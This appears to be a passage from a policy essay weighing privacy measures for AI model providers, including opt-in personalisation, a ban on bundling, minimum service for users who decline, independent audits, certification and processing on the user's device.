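Making personalisation opt-in would stop providers from treating inaction as agreement, but it would leave more people on the unpersonalised service. If that service is poor, changing only the default could make more people worse off. Providers might also lose advertising income. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* reports a sharp fall in publishers' ad revenue when cookies are removed. Assistant providers would probably lose less, because they can still choose ads based on the current conversation.

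Separate choices for better answers, advertising and training would add only two decisions for each user. ChatGPT already has a switch for each, so offering separate choices is workable. Enforcing them inside the system is harder, because one message can contain both a recipe request and a diagnosis. Sampson and Bogen point out that developers must build special safeguards to prevent misuse of sensitive details in such unstructured text.

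A ban on bundling is probably the easiest of the six to check, since an auditor can decline and then try each tool. Under such a ban, Google would have to let users refuse training without losing Gems or the Gmail connection. Each independent switch doubles the number of combinations engineers have to support, so five switches produce 32. Regulators could limit this work by requiring separation only where users have a clear reason to want one feature without the other.

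A minimum generic service rule would go further and require providers to give decliners the same model, message limits and tools as users who opt in, unless the missing data makes a difference unavoidable. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a partial precedent in which very large platforms must offer recommendations without profiling, but that duty sets no minimum quality. If a rule only required providers to treat decliners and users who were never asked equally, they could comply by giving both groups a poor service. A better benchmark is what the same model can do with a good general prompt. A separate generic version would cost small companies proportionately more, so a regulator could start with the largest providers.

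Published comparisons would cost a large provider little. Even at a dollar per task, running and grading all 8,500 would cost $8,500. The provider could also create the never-asked group, which outsiders can't. But it could choose easy tasks, so an independent auditor should choose the tasks and keep them secret until the test is over. Providers would also need to repeat the test after each major update, because the results would go out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that undisclosed changes weaken the link between a published evaluation and the system people use.

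Voluntary certification, which ICLE prefers, would need testing too. ICLE cites Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data, as a voluntary tool that became effective once California law recognised it. But *One String to Rule Them All* found that many publishers and advertisers lacked the systems to pass on or receive such choices reliably. Likewise, a provider certified only for offering an opt-out might not apply it reliably.

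Processing on the user's device would remove some of the reasons to decline. Sampson and Bogen note that some developers are prioritising this or more secure cloud systems, and suggest that a phone could even fine-tune a model on its owner's data. A simpler design would keep all memories on the phone and send only the relevant one with each question. If the user asked for a dinner recipe, the provider would receive "allergic to nuts" but not the other memories. The provider would still learn that fact, and could build its own record unless it promised to delete each question after answering it.

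Running the whole assistant on the phone would avoid this, but users might have to accept a weaker model or buy a better phone, so privacy could again be too expensive for many of them. Few users may choose the local version at first, and Amazon's experience with the Echo suggests that a provider can then cite low use to justify withdrawing it. A requirement to process data on the device would therefore need to set a minimum quality for that option and a minimum period of support.
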